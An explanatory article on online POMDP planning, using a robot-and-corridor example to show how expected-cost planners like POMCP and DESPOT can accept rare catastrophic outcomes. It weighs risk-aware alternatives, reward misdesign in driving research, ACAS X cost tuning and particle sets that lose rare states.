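# Expected-cost objectives, dangerous states and risk-aware alternatives in online POMDP planning

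## How an online planner acts when it cannot see the true state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts over time without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The agent receives only noisy observations, which it uses to maintain a probability for each possible state. Roboticists use POMDPs for problems such as driving among pedestrians with unknown intentions or searching a building for victims. Exact solutions are practical to compute only for small problems, so many systems plan online. They search ahead from the current situation, take one action, and search again.

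### The model and the corridor example

A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations. A transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An observation model $Z(o \mid s',a)$ gives the probability of then receiving observation $o$. A cost function $c(s,a)$ gives the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The horizon is the number of steps over which costs count, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost incurred $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Most papers in the field maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so the two conventions pick the same actions.

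Suppose a robot stands at the mouth of an unlit corridor that is in one of two states, either clear or hiding a drop in the floor. Entering costs 0 if the corridor is clear and 100 if there is a drop. A detour costs 15 in either state. Before it moves, the robot can also scan the floor, which costs 0 and doesn't change the corridor. The scan returns one of two readings, "floor" or "gap". It reads "floor" 90% of the time when the corridor is clear and 30% of the time when there is a drop.

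The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the states, given all its past actions and observations. Say that before the scan the belief puts 0.25 on the drop. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \eta \, Z(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

Here $\eta$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The sum applies the transition model to the old belief, and $Z$ then weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state. A scan doesn't change the state, so only the weighting matters here. If the sensor reads "floor", the drop has weight 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and the clear corridor has weight 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. These add up to 0.75, the probability of a "floor" reading. Dividing by 0.75 gives a probability of 0.1 for the drop and 0.9 for the clear corridor. A "gap" reading would have raised the drop's probability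 to 0.7.

After the "floor" reading, the situation is the same as in the corridor example. There is a drop with probability 0.1, the corridor costs 0 or 100, the detour costs 15, and no more scans are available.

### Expected cumulative cost

The planner does not know the state, so it cannot simply look up $c(s,a)$. The standard definition takes the average of the state costs, weighted by the belief:

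$$c(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, c(s,a)$$

*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) defines the reward of a belief as the average reward over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and so do the other standard treatments. The average cost of the corridor is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, although any single trip costs either 0 or 100. The average cost of the detour is 15.

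Most plans last longer than one step, and later actions can depend on what the agent observes in the meantime. The belief summarises everything in the history that bears on those later choices. That allows a recursive equation, which Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, write for rewards and which reads as follows for costs:

$$V^*(b) = \min_a \Big[ c(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \Big]$$

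$V^*(b)$ is the lowest expected cumulative cost that any plan can achieve from belief $b$, and $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The equation averages over the states in the current belief and over the observations that might come next. The minimum is inside the average over observations because the agent chooses again after each observation.

The robot's choice just before the scan illustrates the equation (with $\gamma = 1$). Without a scan, the corridor has an expected cost of 0.25 × 100 = 25 and the detour costs 15, so the lowest expected cost is 15. With a scan, a "floor" reading has probability 0.75 and lowers the corridor's expected cost to 10, so the robot takes the corridor. A "gap" reading has probability 0.25 and raises it to 70, so the robot takes the detour. Scanning first therefore has an expected cost of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 15 = 11.25, which is better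 than 15 even though the scan doesn't move the robot.

Anything larger than this requires far more computation. A complete tree of possible futures to depth $D$ has on the order of $|A|^D |O|^D$ beliefs, where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. A problem with 4 actions and 1,024 observations has about 17 million beliefs two steps ahead and 69 billion three steps ahead. Each exact Bayes update also has to run over every state.

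### One planning cycle in POMCP

POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) avoids both problems by sampling. Silver and Veness introduced it in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* in 2010, and it remains the usual point of reference. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), a paper on planning under logical specifications, describes it as widely adopted. POMCP needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state, observation and cost, so it can plan without being given the probabilities of those outcomes.

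Before the scan, POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sample states, or particles, a quarter of which have a drop. Each simulation draws one particle and treats it as the true state until the simulation ends. If 1,000 simulations begin with a scan, about 250 of them start from a drop, and the simulator returns "floor" in about 75 of those. Of the 750 that start from a clear corridor, about 675 return "floor". The search tree's node for the history "scan, floor" therefore collects about 750 states, about 75 of them with a drop. The share is 0.1, the same answer as before, and POMCP reaches it without applying Bayes' rule.

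Inside the tree, POMCP balances actions that have looked cheap so far against actions that it has hardly tried. In cost form, it takes the action with the smallest value of

$$V(ha) - \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $N$ counts visits, $V(ha)$ is the average cost of the simulations that took action $a$ after $h$, and $\kappa$ sets the appetite for exploring. When a simulation runs off the edge of the tree, POMCP adds one node there and finishes the run with a default policy, which may be no more than random moves. It then backs the total cost $C$ up the path that the simulation took, updating a running average at each action:

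$$V(ha) \leftarrow V(ha) + \frac{C - V(ha)}{N(ha)}$$

After nine simulated entries into a clear corridor, the average cost is 0. A tenth simulation, which starts from a state where the corridor has a drop, has a cost of 100 and raises the average to 10.

When the time budget runs out, the planner takes the action with the lowest average at the root. In this example, that is the scan, whose average is about 11.25 given enough simulations. The robot then carries out the scan, and the sensor reads "floor". The node "scan, floor" becomes the root of the next search, and its particles become the robot's new belief. POMCP throws away the rest of the tree because those histories can no longer happen. The next search compares the corridor with the detour.

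A search may leave too few particles for the planner to continue with. Silver and Veness therefore add more by running old particles through the simulator and keeping the results whose simulated observation matches the real one. On larger problems, they also add slightly altered copies of existing particles.

The averages in the tree are not exactly the $V^*$ of the equation because they include simulations that tried a poor action to learn about it, while the equation takes the minimum over actions. The selection rule sends a growing share of visits to the best action, and Silver and Veness prove that the averages converge to the optimal values if the starting belief is correct. However, Ye and colleagues point to a worst case in which the running time needed to converge is a tower of exponentials. Kong and Indelman gave the first probabilistic error bounds for a finite number of simulations,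 but they had to replace the logarithm in the selection rule with a power of the visit count.

POMCP did well in practice from the start. Its best-known test is PocMan, a version of Pac-Man in which the player senses little more than the nearby walls, food and ghosts. The game has about $10^{56}$ states, 4 actions and 1,024 observations. With some hints about sensible moves, POMCP averaged over 300 points, compared with 230 for a planner that ran the same kind of simulations without building a tree.

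### Particle beliefs and the other standard planners

A particle belief approximates a belief with a finite set of weighted sample states. POMCP gives every particle the same weight. The alternative is to keep all the particles and multiply each weight by the likelihood of the observation, $w_i' = w_i \, Z(o \mid s_i', a)$. Suppose there are four particles of weight 1, three clear and one with a drop. After a "floor" reading, each clear particle has weight 0.9 and the drop particle has weight 0.3. The total is 3.0, so the drop's share is again 0.1. The cost of an action is then the weighted average over particles, $\sum_i w_i c(s_i,a) / \sum_i w_i$.

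*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) shows that planning with beliefs made of sampled states (particles) gives values close to the true ones with high probability. The number of particles required depends on the planning depth and on how much more probable an observation can be in one state than it is on average, but not directly on the number of states. The guarantee concerns expected values, and a belief can still contain no particle for a rare state.

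Weights matter most when observations are continuous, such as laser range readings. No two simulated readings are then identical, so each node of a POMCP tree ends up with a single particle, and the search proceeds as if one observation revealed the true state. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, proposed two planners that avoid this. Both limit the branches at a node to $kN^\alpha$ after $N$ visits, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are tuning constants, so simulations have to share branches.

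- POMCPOW still simulates one state at a time, but adds each simulated state to a shared branch with a weight. Beliefs at often-visited nodes grow richer as the search goes on.
- PFT-DPW simulates whole particle beliefs. Every node holds a fixed number of particles, and 20 were enough in the authors' tests.

In one of those tests, the agent has to walk away from its goal to a lit area, find out where it is, and come back. POMCPOW and PFT-DPW earned rewards of 56 and 57 (higher is better), while POMCP with limited branching but no weights earned −7. Plain POMCP earned 61 once the observations were sorted into bins, but binning did not help in the same way on problems with more complicated observations.

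DESPOT, the planner of Ye and colleagues, samples $K$ scenarios before it searches. Each scenario is a starting state plus a sequence of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. DESPOT then searches one tree for a policy that does well on average across the scenarios. Upper and lower bounds on the value guide the search, and a penalty on large policies keeps it from overfitting to the sampled scenarios. As few as 500 scenarios worked on some very large problems.

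Sparse sampling is an older, simpler method. It draws a fixed number $C$ of observations for every action at every node and expands all the resulting nodes, so its tree has about $(|A|C)^D$ nodes, compared with $|A|^D K$ for DESPOT. It is useful mainly for proofs, and Lim and colleagues use a version with particle beliefs in theirs.

### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Newer planners beat POMCP by wide margins, and much of the gain comes from speed. The planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel on a laptop's graphics processor. In a navigation task on a partly known map, it reached the goal in 94% of runs, compared with 75% for DESPOT and 21% for POMCP. The older planners ran on the ordinary processor, so the difference is partly due to hardware. But in a second task, where two robots collect rocks, DESPOT and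 POMCP still scored lower with 10 seconds per step than the new planner did with 0.01 seconds.

Small problems show a gap as well. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) compares planners on a sensing task where the best possible score is 7.45. POMCP scored 5.47 with 768 simulator calls per decision and only 5.52 with four times as many. Sparse-PFT, a simplified relative of PFT-DPW, scored 7.18 with 2,688 calls.

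Existing planners tend to do poorly when they must look more than about 15 steps ahead, according to *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own planner uses a very fast path planner to propose whole sequences of actions, and it handled problems that need up to 3,000 steps of lookahead. However, it maximizes a slightly different objective, expected reward minus a penalty for deviating from the proposals, so its best plan may not be the best one for the original problem.

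Other work changes how the planner represents its belief. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) sample only the part of the state whose distribution is hard to compute analytically, such as the robot's own position. Each particle stores exact or near-exact distributions for the rest. With this method, a search-and-rescue robot planned better using far fewer particles.

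*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) replaces the particles stored at each node with a learned vector from which the search can generate new states. The paper motivates this with an example in which two cells may each hold an object. In one belief exactly one cell is full, and in the other both are full or both are empty. Each cell is full with probability one half in both beliefs, so a planner that summarises its belief cell by cell cannot tell them apart. The paper's planner performed best or close to best on all six test configurations, while each of the four rivals, including POMCPOW and DESPOT, fell well behind on at least one.

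*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the particles for a household robot, which are guesses about where unseen objects are and what the user wants. A planner built on DESPOT then searches over these particles, and the robot takes one action before replanning.

In these benchmarks, harm is a penalty added into the total reward. In PocMan, the player loses 100 points for dying and gains 10 for eating a food pellet. Hoerger and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a conference hall with 300 people in it, with a penalty of 200 for bumping into someone and a reward of 1,000 for getting across. The robot got across in every trial, but when everyone nearby tended to move towards it, it bumped into people an average of 0.8 times per crossing.

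## How an average over beliefs can approve a dangerous action

With the rewards and penalties used in the conference-hall test, a crossing in which the robot bumped into four people still scored 200 points more than standing still, ignoring discounting and other penalties. Whoever sets these values decides how much harm the robot may do for a given amount of progress. Critics of expected-cost objectives argue that averaging can then hide a danger, while defenders reply that it doesn't if the values are right.

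### The masking argument

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, write that averaging over a belief can "mask dangerous states in the tail", meaning states that are improbable but very costly. The argument has three premises:

- The expected cost of an action is linear in the probabilities. Each state adds its probability times its cost, and nothing else about the distribution enters the sum.
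- The planner ranks actions by this number alone, plus the expected cost of whatever follows, which is also an average.
- Two actions can have the same average cost and very different worst cases.

Actions with the same expected cost tie in the planner's ranking. A fixed charge of 10, a 10% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 all have an expected cost of 10. If the expected cost of the last option were 9, the planner would choose it over the fixed charge.

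The corridor example works the same way. The corridor's average of 10 is lower than the detour's 15, so the robot enters, even though it will fall one time in ten.

Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because the expected total cost of any fixed plan is also linear in the starting belief. Take the plan from the scan example: scan, enter if the sensor reads "floor", and take the detour if it reads "gap". If the corridor is clear, this plan costs 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 on average. If there is a drop, it costs 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 15 = 40.5. With $p$ for the probability of a drop before the scan, the expected cost is

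$$1.5\,(1-p) + 40.5\,p = 1.5 + 39p$$

which gives the familiar 11.25 at $p = 0.25$. Entering without a scan costs $100p$, and going straight to the detour costs 15. The planner picks whichever of these three straight lines is lowest at the current belief. At $p = 0.25$ that is the scanning plan, and a robot that follows it falls in 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% of runs. The detour costs only 3.75 more on average and never leads to a fall.

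A planner with the exact belief and unlimited computing time would make the same choices, so this is not caused by an inaccurate belief or too little search. A planner whose particles happen to include no drop would also enter, but for a different reason: it would estimate the average as 0 when the true figure is 10.

If no cost is negative, an expected cost of $m$ means that the probability of a cost of $C$ or more is at most $m/C$ (Markov's inequality). An expected cost of 10 therefore allows at most a 10% chance of a cost of 100 or more, and the corridor is exactly at that limit. But many benchmarks also include rewards, and the bound then no longer applies, because a gain in the good states can cancel a loss in the bad ones.

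Pariente and Indelman built one of their tests around this kind of cancellation. In a chase game called ContinuousLaserTag, each step in a danger zone earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0. This is the corridor example with 10 points added to every outcome. Because the average is 0, the objective used by POMCPOW and PFT-DPW gave them no reason to stay out of the danger zones. Over 500 episodes, POMCPOW averaged 4.0 steps per episode in the zones and PFT-DPW averaged 2.4.

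The danger in that game, however, comes from a random draw rather than a hidden state. The averaging is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A robot can scan a corridor to check for a drop, but no sensor can reveal the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet.

### A price that already includes the risk

The main objection to the masking argument is that entering the corridor is the right choice if a fall costs 100 and a detour costs 15. Over 1,000 such trips, falls in the corridor would cost about 10,000 in total, while detours would cost 15,000. An owner who still prefers the detour must think a fall costs more than 100.

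In that case, the owner should raise the price. The robot enters as long as the probability of a drop times the cost of a fall is less than the cost of the detour. The break-even price is therefore

$$C^* = \frac{\text{cost of the detour}}{\text{probability of a drop}} = \frac{15}{0.1} = 150$$

At any price above 150, the same planner with the same belief takes the detour.

An owner with one robot and one corridor might reply that averages over 1,000 trips are irrelevant. But the objection doesn't depend on repetition. It relies on a theorem about single choices between gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem makes four assumptions about a person's preferences:

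- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

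A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility, which is a number assigned to each outcome. The person's preferences determine these numbers, apart from their zero point and unit.

Continuity also provides a way to measure the costs. If a clear corridor costs 0 and the detour costs 15, the owner can state how probable a drop would have to be for the two routes to be equally good. If that probability is $q$, a fall must cost $15/q$. An answer of 15% implies a cost of 100, and an answer of 1% implies 1,500.

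The strongest defence of averaging is that the penalty for a fall should reflect the owner's feelings about the worst case before the planner averages anything. A penalty of 100 means that the owner would accept up to a 15% chance of a fall to save one detour. If the owner is shocked that the robot entered when the chance was 10%, the penalty was too low.

A planner that minimises an expectation can also account for risk aversion. Suppose the owner would rather lose 10 for certain than take a 10% chance of losing 100, although both cost 10 on average. A utility that is a curved function of the total cost can express this preference. If the owner's displeasure grows with the square of the total cost, the corridor scores 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 and the detour scores 15² = 225, so the robot takes the detour. For this one choice, squaring has the same effect as leaving the detour at 15 and raising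 the cost of a fall to about 667.

In longer plans, the curve has to apply to the total cost, not to each step. Two detours that cost 15 each have a total cost of 30, which gives 900 when squared, while squaring each cost separately and adding the results gives 450. A planner with a curved utility therefore has to track the cost so far. POMCP could do this by adding that cost to the total of each simulated run and backing up the curved value instead of the plain cost. Conditional value at risk, a tail-risk measure, amounts to a cost curve with a kink whose position depends on the plan.

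### Setting the price of a catastrophe

The defence assumes that someone can assign the right values to outcomes, but published work on self-driving cars suggests that people often assign bad ones. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions that researchers had used to train driving programs by trial and error. They could calculate the score of a whole trip for nine of these functions. Seven of them gave a higher score to a car that drove halfway to its destination and then crashed than to a car that stayed parked.

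They then applied the indifference test to find how rarely a car had to crash for driving to score better than staying parked. Even with the strictest of the nine functions, driving would have scored better for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which the paper exempts from real-world standards, but the others were meant for ordinary driving.

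Trial and error is a likely reason that the crash penalties are low. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with how the program drove. Low penalties also help during training, because a program that can't yet drive well will crash often, and with a realistic penalty it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the program's driving improves.

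These findings count against the numbers that researchers chose, not against expected utility itself. Knox and colleagues propose better numbers as the remedy, and one of their suggestions is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation does this for deaths. In 2020, it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. The figure applies to small changes in risk, which is the kind of trade-off a planner usually faces. So a defender of expected utility can fairly say that public agencies already put prices on terrible outcomes.

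Even a carefully tuned penalty may not suit a new task. The table shows the highest probability of a drop at which the robot still enters, for four penalties and two detour lengths.

| Cost of a fall | Detour costs 15 | Detour costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | enters at any probability |
| 150 | 10% | enters unless a drop is certain |
| 1,500 | 1% | 10% |
| 15,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Suppose an engineer wants the robot to refuse any corridor with more than a 1% chance of a drop. In a building with short detours, a penalty of 1,500 for a fall achieves this. In a building where detours are ten times as long, the same penalty allows a 10% chance, and the engineer has to raise it to 15,000 to restore the 1% limit. Accepting more risk to avoid a longer detour is reasonable if 1,500 reflects how bad a fall is, but here the engineer chose it only because it gave the right behaviour in the first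 building. Knox and colleagues similarly argue that rewards tuned by trial and error may suit the setting in which the designer tested them but have unknown effects elsewhere.

The risk of a fall also grows with the number of decisions. A robot that enters 50 corridors in a shift, each with a 1% chance of a drop, has about a 39% chance of falling at least once. An engineer can't work out this cumulative risk from the penalty of 1,500.

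Discounting also lowers the effective cost of a later fall. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a cost of 100 that lies 30 steps ahead counts as only about 21. If the drop is 30 steps into the corridor and the robot incurs the cost of the detour immediately, the break-even cost of a fall rises from 150 to about 700. An engineer who chose the discount to make the search easier may not realise that it also reduces the weight given to distant falls.

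Setting the cost of a fall too high causes the opposite problem. Suppose the detour also has a 0.2% chance of a fall, and abandoning the errand costs 40. If a fall costs 1,500, the detour has an expected cost of 15 + 3 = 18 and the robot takes it. If a fall costs 15,000, the detour's expected cost is 15 + 30 = 45 and the robot abandons the errand. It takes the detour only when the cost of a fall is between about 153 and 12,500. If a fall really does cost 15,000, abandoning the errand is the right decision. But if the true cost is 1,500 and an engineer multiplied it by ten as a precaution, the robot abandons an errand it should have completed.

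Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConstrainedZero* that safety requirements in industries such as aviation and finance often take the form of a target failure probability rather than a penalty for failure. Their planner accepts such a target directly. For the comparison planner, which uses penalties, they had to try values from 10 to 1,000 to see what failure rate each produced.

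Adjusting a penalty can also miss the target altogether. Before the scan, when the probability of a drop is 0.25, the robot's behaviour depends on the price of a fall as follows:

- Below about 21, it enters whatever the scan shows and falls in 25% of runs.
- Between 21 and 150, it enters only after a "floor" reading and falls in 7.5% of runs.
- Above 150, it always takes the detour and never falls.

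An owner may tolerate a 5% failure rate, but whatever penalty they set for failure, the robot either exceeds that rate or takes no risk at all.

### Tuned costs in aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation engineers built one safety system on expected cost and spent years adjusting the cost assigned to each outcome. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large aircraft worldwide, instead follows a large set of hand-written rules. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One pilot had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling the crew to climb. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the other aircraft, but its rules didn't allow that.

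*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the successor system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed. Its designers assign a large cost to a near midair collision and small costs to alerts. They also assign costs to reversing an instruction or demanding a faster climb or descent. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In each state, the cost of telling the pilot to climb is the cost of the alert plus the average cost of the states that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late. The model may need as many as 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes and produces a table of the best action in each state.

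In flight, ACAS X represents its uncertainty about the aircraft's positions and speeds as a set of weighted samples, much like a particle belief. Once a second, it uses these samples to look up an action in the table. It therefore plans before the flight rather than online like POMCP, but both minimise expected accumulated cost.

That objective can produce sensible caution. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to delay the alert briefly until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because an instruction given too soon might need reversing. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since that older system has no such delay.

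*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning ACAS X over fifteen months. With the first round's costs, ACAS X reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the cost of a reversal and set the cost of any further reversal in the same encounter to infinity. By the last round, ACAS X reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. Early versions also issued climb and descend instructions more often than TCAS did. The team corrected this by raising the cost of alerts and adding a cost that grew with the difference between the instruction and what the aircraft was already doing.

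An infinite cost breaks the continuity assumption, because no benefit can make up for it. The infinite cost worked here because a reversal is the system's own action, so the system can always choose not to do it. An infinite cost for a collision would be useless if every available action leaves some chance of one, because all the actions would then have an infinite expected cost and the planner couldn't choose between them.

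After each round, the team ran ACAS X on millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of US air traffic, and on more than 100,000 encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts in real flights. They required it to match or beat TCAS on every measure, rather than judging it by expected cost.

The main safety measure was the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. The team also separately counted the near collisions that the system caused, because the overall ratio could obscure them. Those fell from 1.62% with TCAS to 0.81% with ACAS X.

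ACAS X is good evidence that expected cost can be the basis of a very safe system, but much weaker evidence that designers can know the right costs in advance. Holland and colleagues describe a team that adjusted the costs until the failure rates and the pilots' experience were acceptable. A simplified benchmark that Moss and colleagues modelled on ACAS X shows how much depends on these values. It assigns a cost of 100 to a near midair collision and 1 to a first alert, so a first alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

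Simulation can also test only what its designers think to include. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model behind the table did not include such approaches. The team found this because they had a separate set of simulations for that procedure.

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that don't depend on sampled encounters. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues identified the positions and movements for which the advice is formally proven safe under stated assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) note in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which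 limits what those analyses guarantee in real encounters.

FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators have since acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. Interest grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofits to existing ones wherever TCAS is now mandatory. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported that Congress was still debating in June how to mandate it.

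Better penalties alone wouldn't have helped the airliner's pilots, because both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X withhold instructions to climb or descend at low altitude. Either system would have given only a warning of nearby traffic. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter version would have warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

### A wrong number or a wrong preference

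The three premises of the masking argument are true, and defenders of expected utility can accept them all. They reject an unstated fourth premise, that a planner ought to distinguish between two actions with the same expected cost. If the costs are true utilities, the owner is indifferent between those actions, so the planner is right to rank them equally.

One group of critics can accept this whole argument, including the second premise, that the planner ranks actions by expected cost, but they object to the costs it uses. An engineer may have chosen those costs to make training easier, or they may add up linearly when the owner's dislike of losses does not. The solution is to set better costs or use a nonlinear utility function, and the planner can still average over its beliefs.

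The ContinuousLaserTag result fits this complaint well. With a loss of 100 points instead of 90, each step in a danger zone would have averaged −1, giving an ordinary planner a reason to stay out. The test shows that standard planners ignore risk when the average is zero, but not that averaging would still be a mistake with better-chosen rewards.

Other critics hold that the preference is wrong. They object to ranking actions by expected utility at all, because they think a planner should give the worst cases extra weight even when every outcome is assigned the correct utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice, but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Critics of this kind usually have to give up the independence assumption, because that assumption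 makes preferences linear in the probabilities.

Giving up independence has a drawback too. Suppose the owner rules out any plan with more than a 5% chance of a fall, then takes the remaining plan with the lowest expected cost. At the entrance to the corridor, where the chance of a drop is 10%, this rule selects the detour.

Suppose the corridor has a door that is locked half the time, forcing the robot to take the detour. Before the robot knows whether the door is open, the plan "enter if the door is open" has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% chance of a fall, which is within the rule's limit. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5, which is less than 15, so the robot chooses it. But if the robot arrives, finds the door open and applies the rule again, the chance of a fall is now 10%, which exceeds the limit, so it turns back and takes the detour.

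An expected-cost planner doesn't reverse its choice like this. The door affects both plans equally when it is locked, so the planner always compares 10 with 15. A supporter of the 5% limit can reply that the limit applies to the whole plan, and that the robot should keep to the plan once it starts. But an online planner starts a new search after every step, so it would then have to keep track of how much of the 5% it has used.

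The corridor alone doesn't show which complaint an owner has, because someone who wants the robot to take the detour may simply think that a fall costs more than 150. The difference becomes visible at the door. An owner may want the robot to plan on entering while it is still at a distance, but to refuse at the open door with the same belief about the drop, and no cost assigned to a fall can reproduce those preferences.

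## Dangerous states that the search or the belief misses

In the corridor example, the robot's estimates are correct, and entering has the lower expected cost. A robot can also walk into a drop because its estimates are wrong. Its samples may happen to contain no drop, or its model may give the drop too low a probability. To an observer, these failures look the same as when a correct average hides the danger, but they need different fixes.

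### How often a sample contains no danger

If a state has probability $p$ and the planner draws $N$ independent particles from the belief, the chance that no particle is in that state is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If a planner draws 200 particles independently from the belief, the chance that it misses a dangerous state entirely is about 13% when the state has a probability of 1 in 100, and 82% when it has a probability of 1 in 1,000. For a 95% chance of drawing the state at least once, the planner needs about 300 particles in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

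Suppose a drop has probability 0.01 and a fall costs 5,000. The corridor's expected cost is 50, so a planner with the exact belief takes the detour. A planner with 200 particles usually does the same, because even one particle with a drop gives an estimate of 25. But 13% of particle sets contain no drop, in which case the estimate is 0 and the robot enters the corridor. If the robot draws new particles in each planning cycle and could enter in any of ten cycles, there is a 76% chance that at least one set contains no drop.

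With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a drop and a fall that costs 50,000, the true average is again 50. The planner's estimate is 0 in 82% of cases and at least 250 in the rest. These estimates average 50 over many particle sets, but no single set gives that value. The error of such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, as Lee and colleagues note, so halving it takes four times as many simulations.

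The search is more likely to miss a rare dangerous state further down the tree. Suppose POMCP runs 10,000 simulations with 4 actions and 10 equally likely observations, and spreads them evenly. Each node one step ahead receives 250 simulations, and each node two steps ahead receives about 6. In practice POMCP favours actions with lower estimated costs, but the observations still divide the simulations. DESPOT tries every action on all the scenarios at a node, so only the observations divide them. With the same 10 observations, 500 scenarios become 50 after one step and 5 after two. If the observations reveal nothing about a 1-in-100 state, there is a 95% chance that none of a node's 5 scenarios includes it.

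Theoretical guarantees also weaken when events are rare. Kong and Indelman's error bounds assume that every possible observation has at least some fixed minimum probability, and the constants in the bounds depend on that minimum.

Faster computation lets a planner use more particles, which makes it less likely to miss a dangerous state. *HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018) ran DESPOT's search on many processor cores and its simulations on a graphics processor, which made planning up to several hundred times faster. With a hundred times as many particles, 60,000 in total, a planner would almost never miss a 1-in-1,000 state, but it would still miss a 1-in-100,000 state 55% of the time.

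### How particle sets lose rare states

A particle set that starts with the right share of drops can lose them later. POMCP refills its set from old particles after each real observation. *POMP++* (2021), a paper on robots that search unfamiliar buildings, points out that this favours states already in the set.

Suppose a set of 200 particles contains two drops, and the robot makes several observations that reveal nothing about the floor. The correct probability of a drop stays at 1%. But if each update draws 200 particles at random from the previous set, the number of drops changes by chance, and once it reaches zero, it stays there. The probability that it has reached zero is 13% after one update, about 54% after five and about 70% after ten.

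*Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (2023) describes the same problem in a robot that looks for a household object. Locations that survive one update are more likely to supply the new particles for the next, so the belief can shrink to part of the building while the object is elsewhere. The belief can also lose states suddenly. According to *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021), when the robot receives an observation that the search rarely or never simulated, the new root of the search tree has a poor belief or doesn't exist.

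In their analysis, Pariente and Indelman keep every particle and change only its weight, which avoids losing particles through resampling. This approach can't restore a state that was missing from the start, and risk measures that depend only on the worst outcomes also need enough particles among those outcomes.

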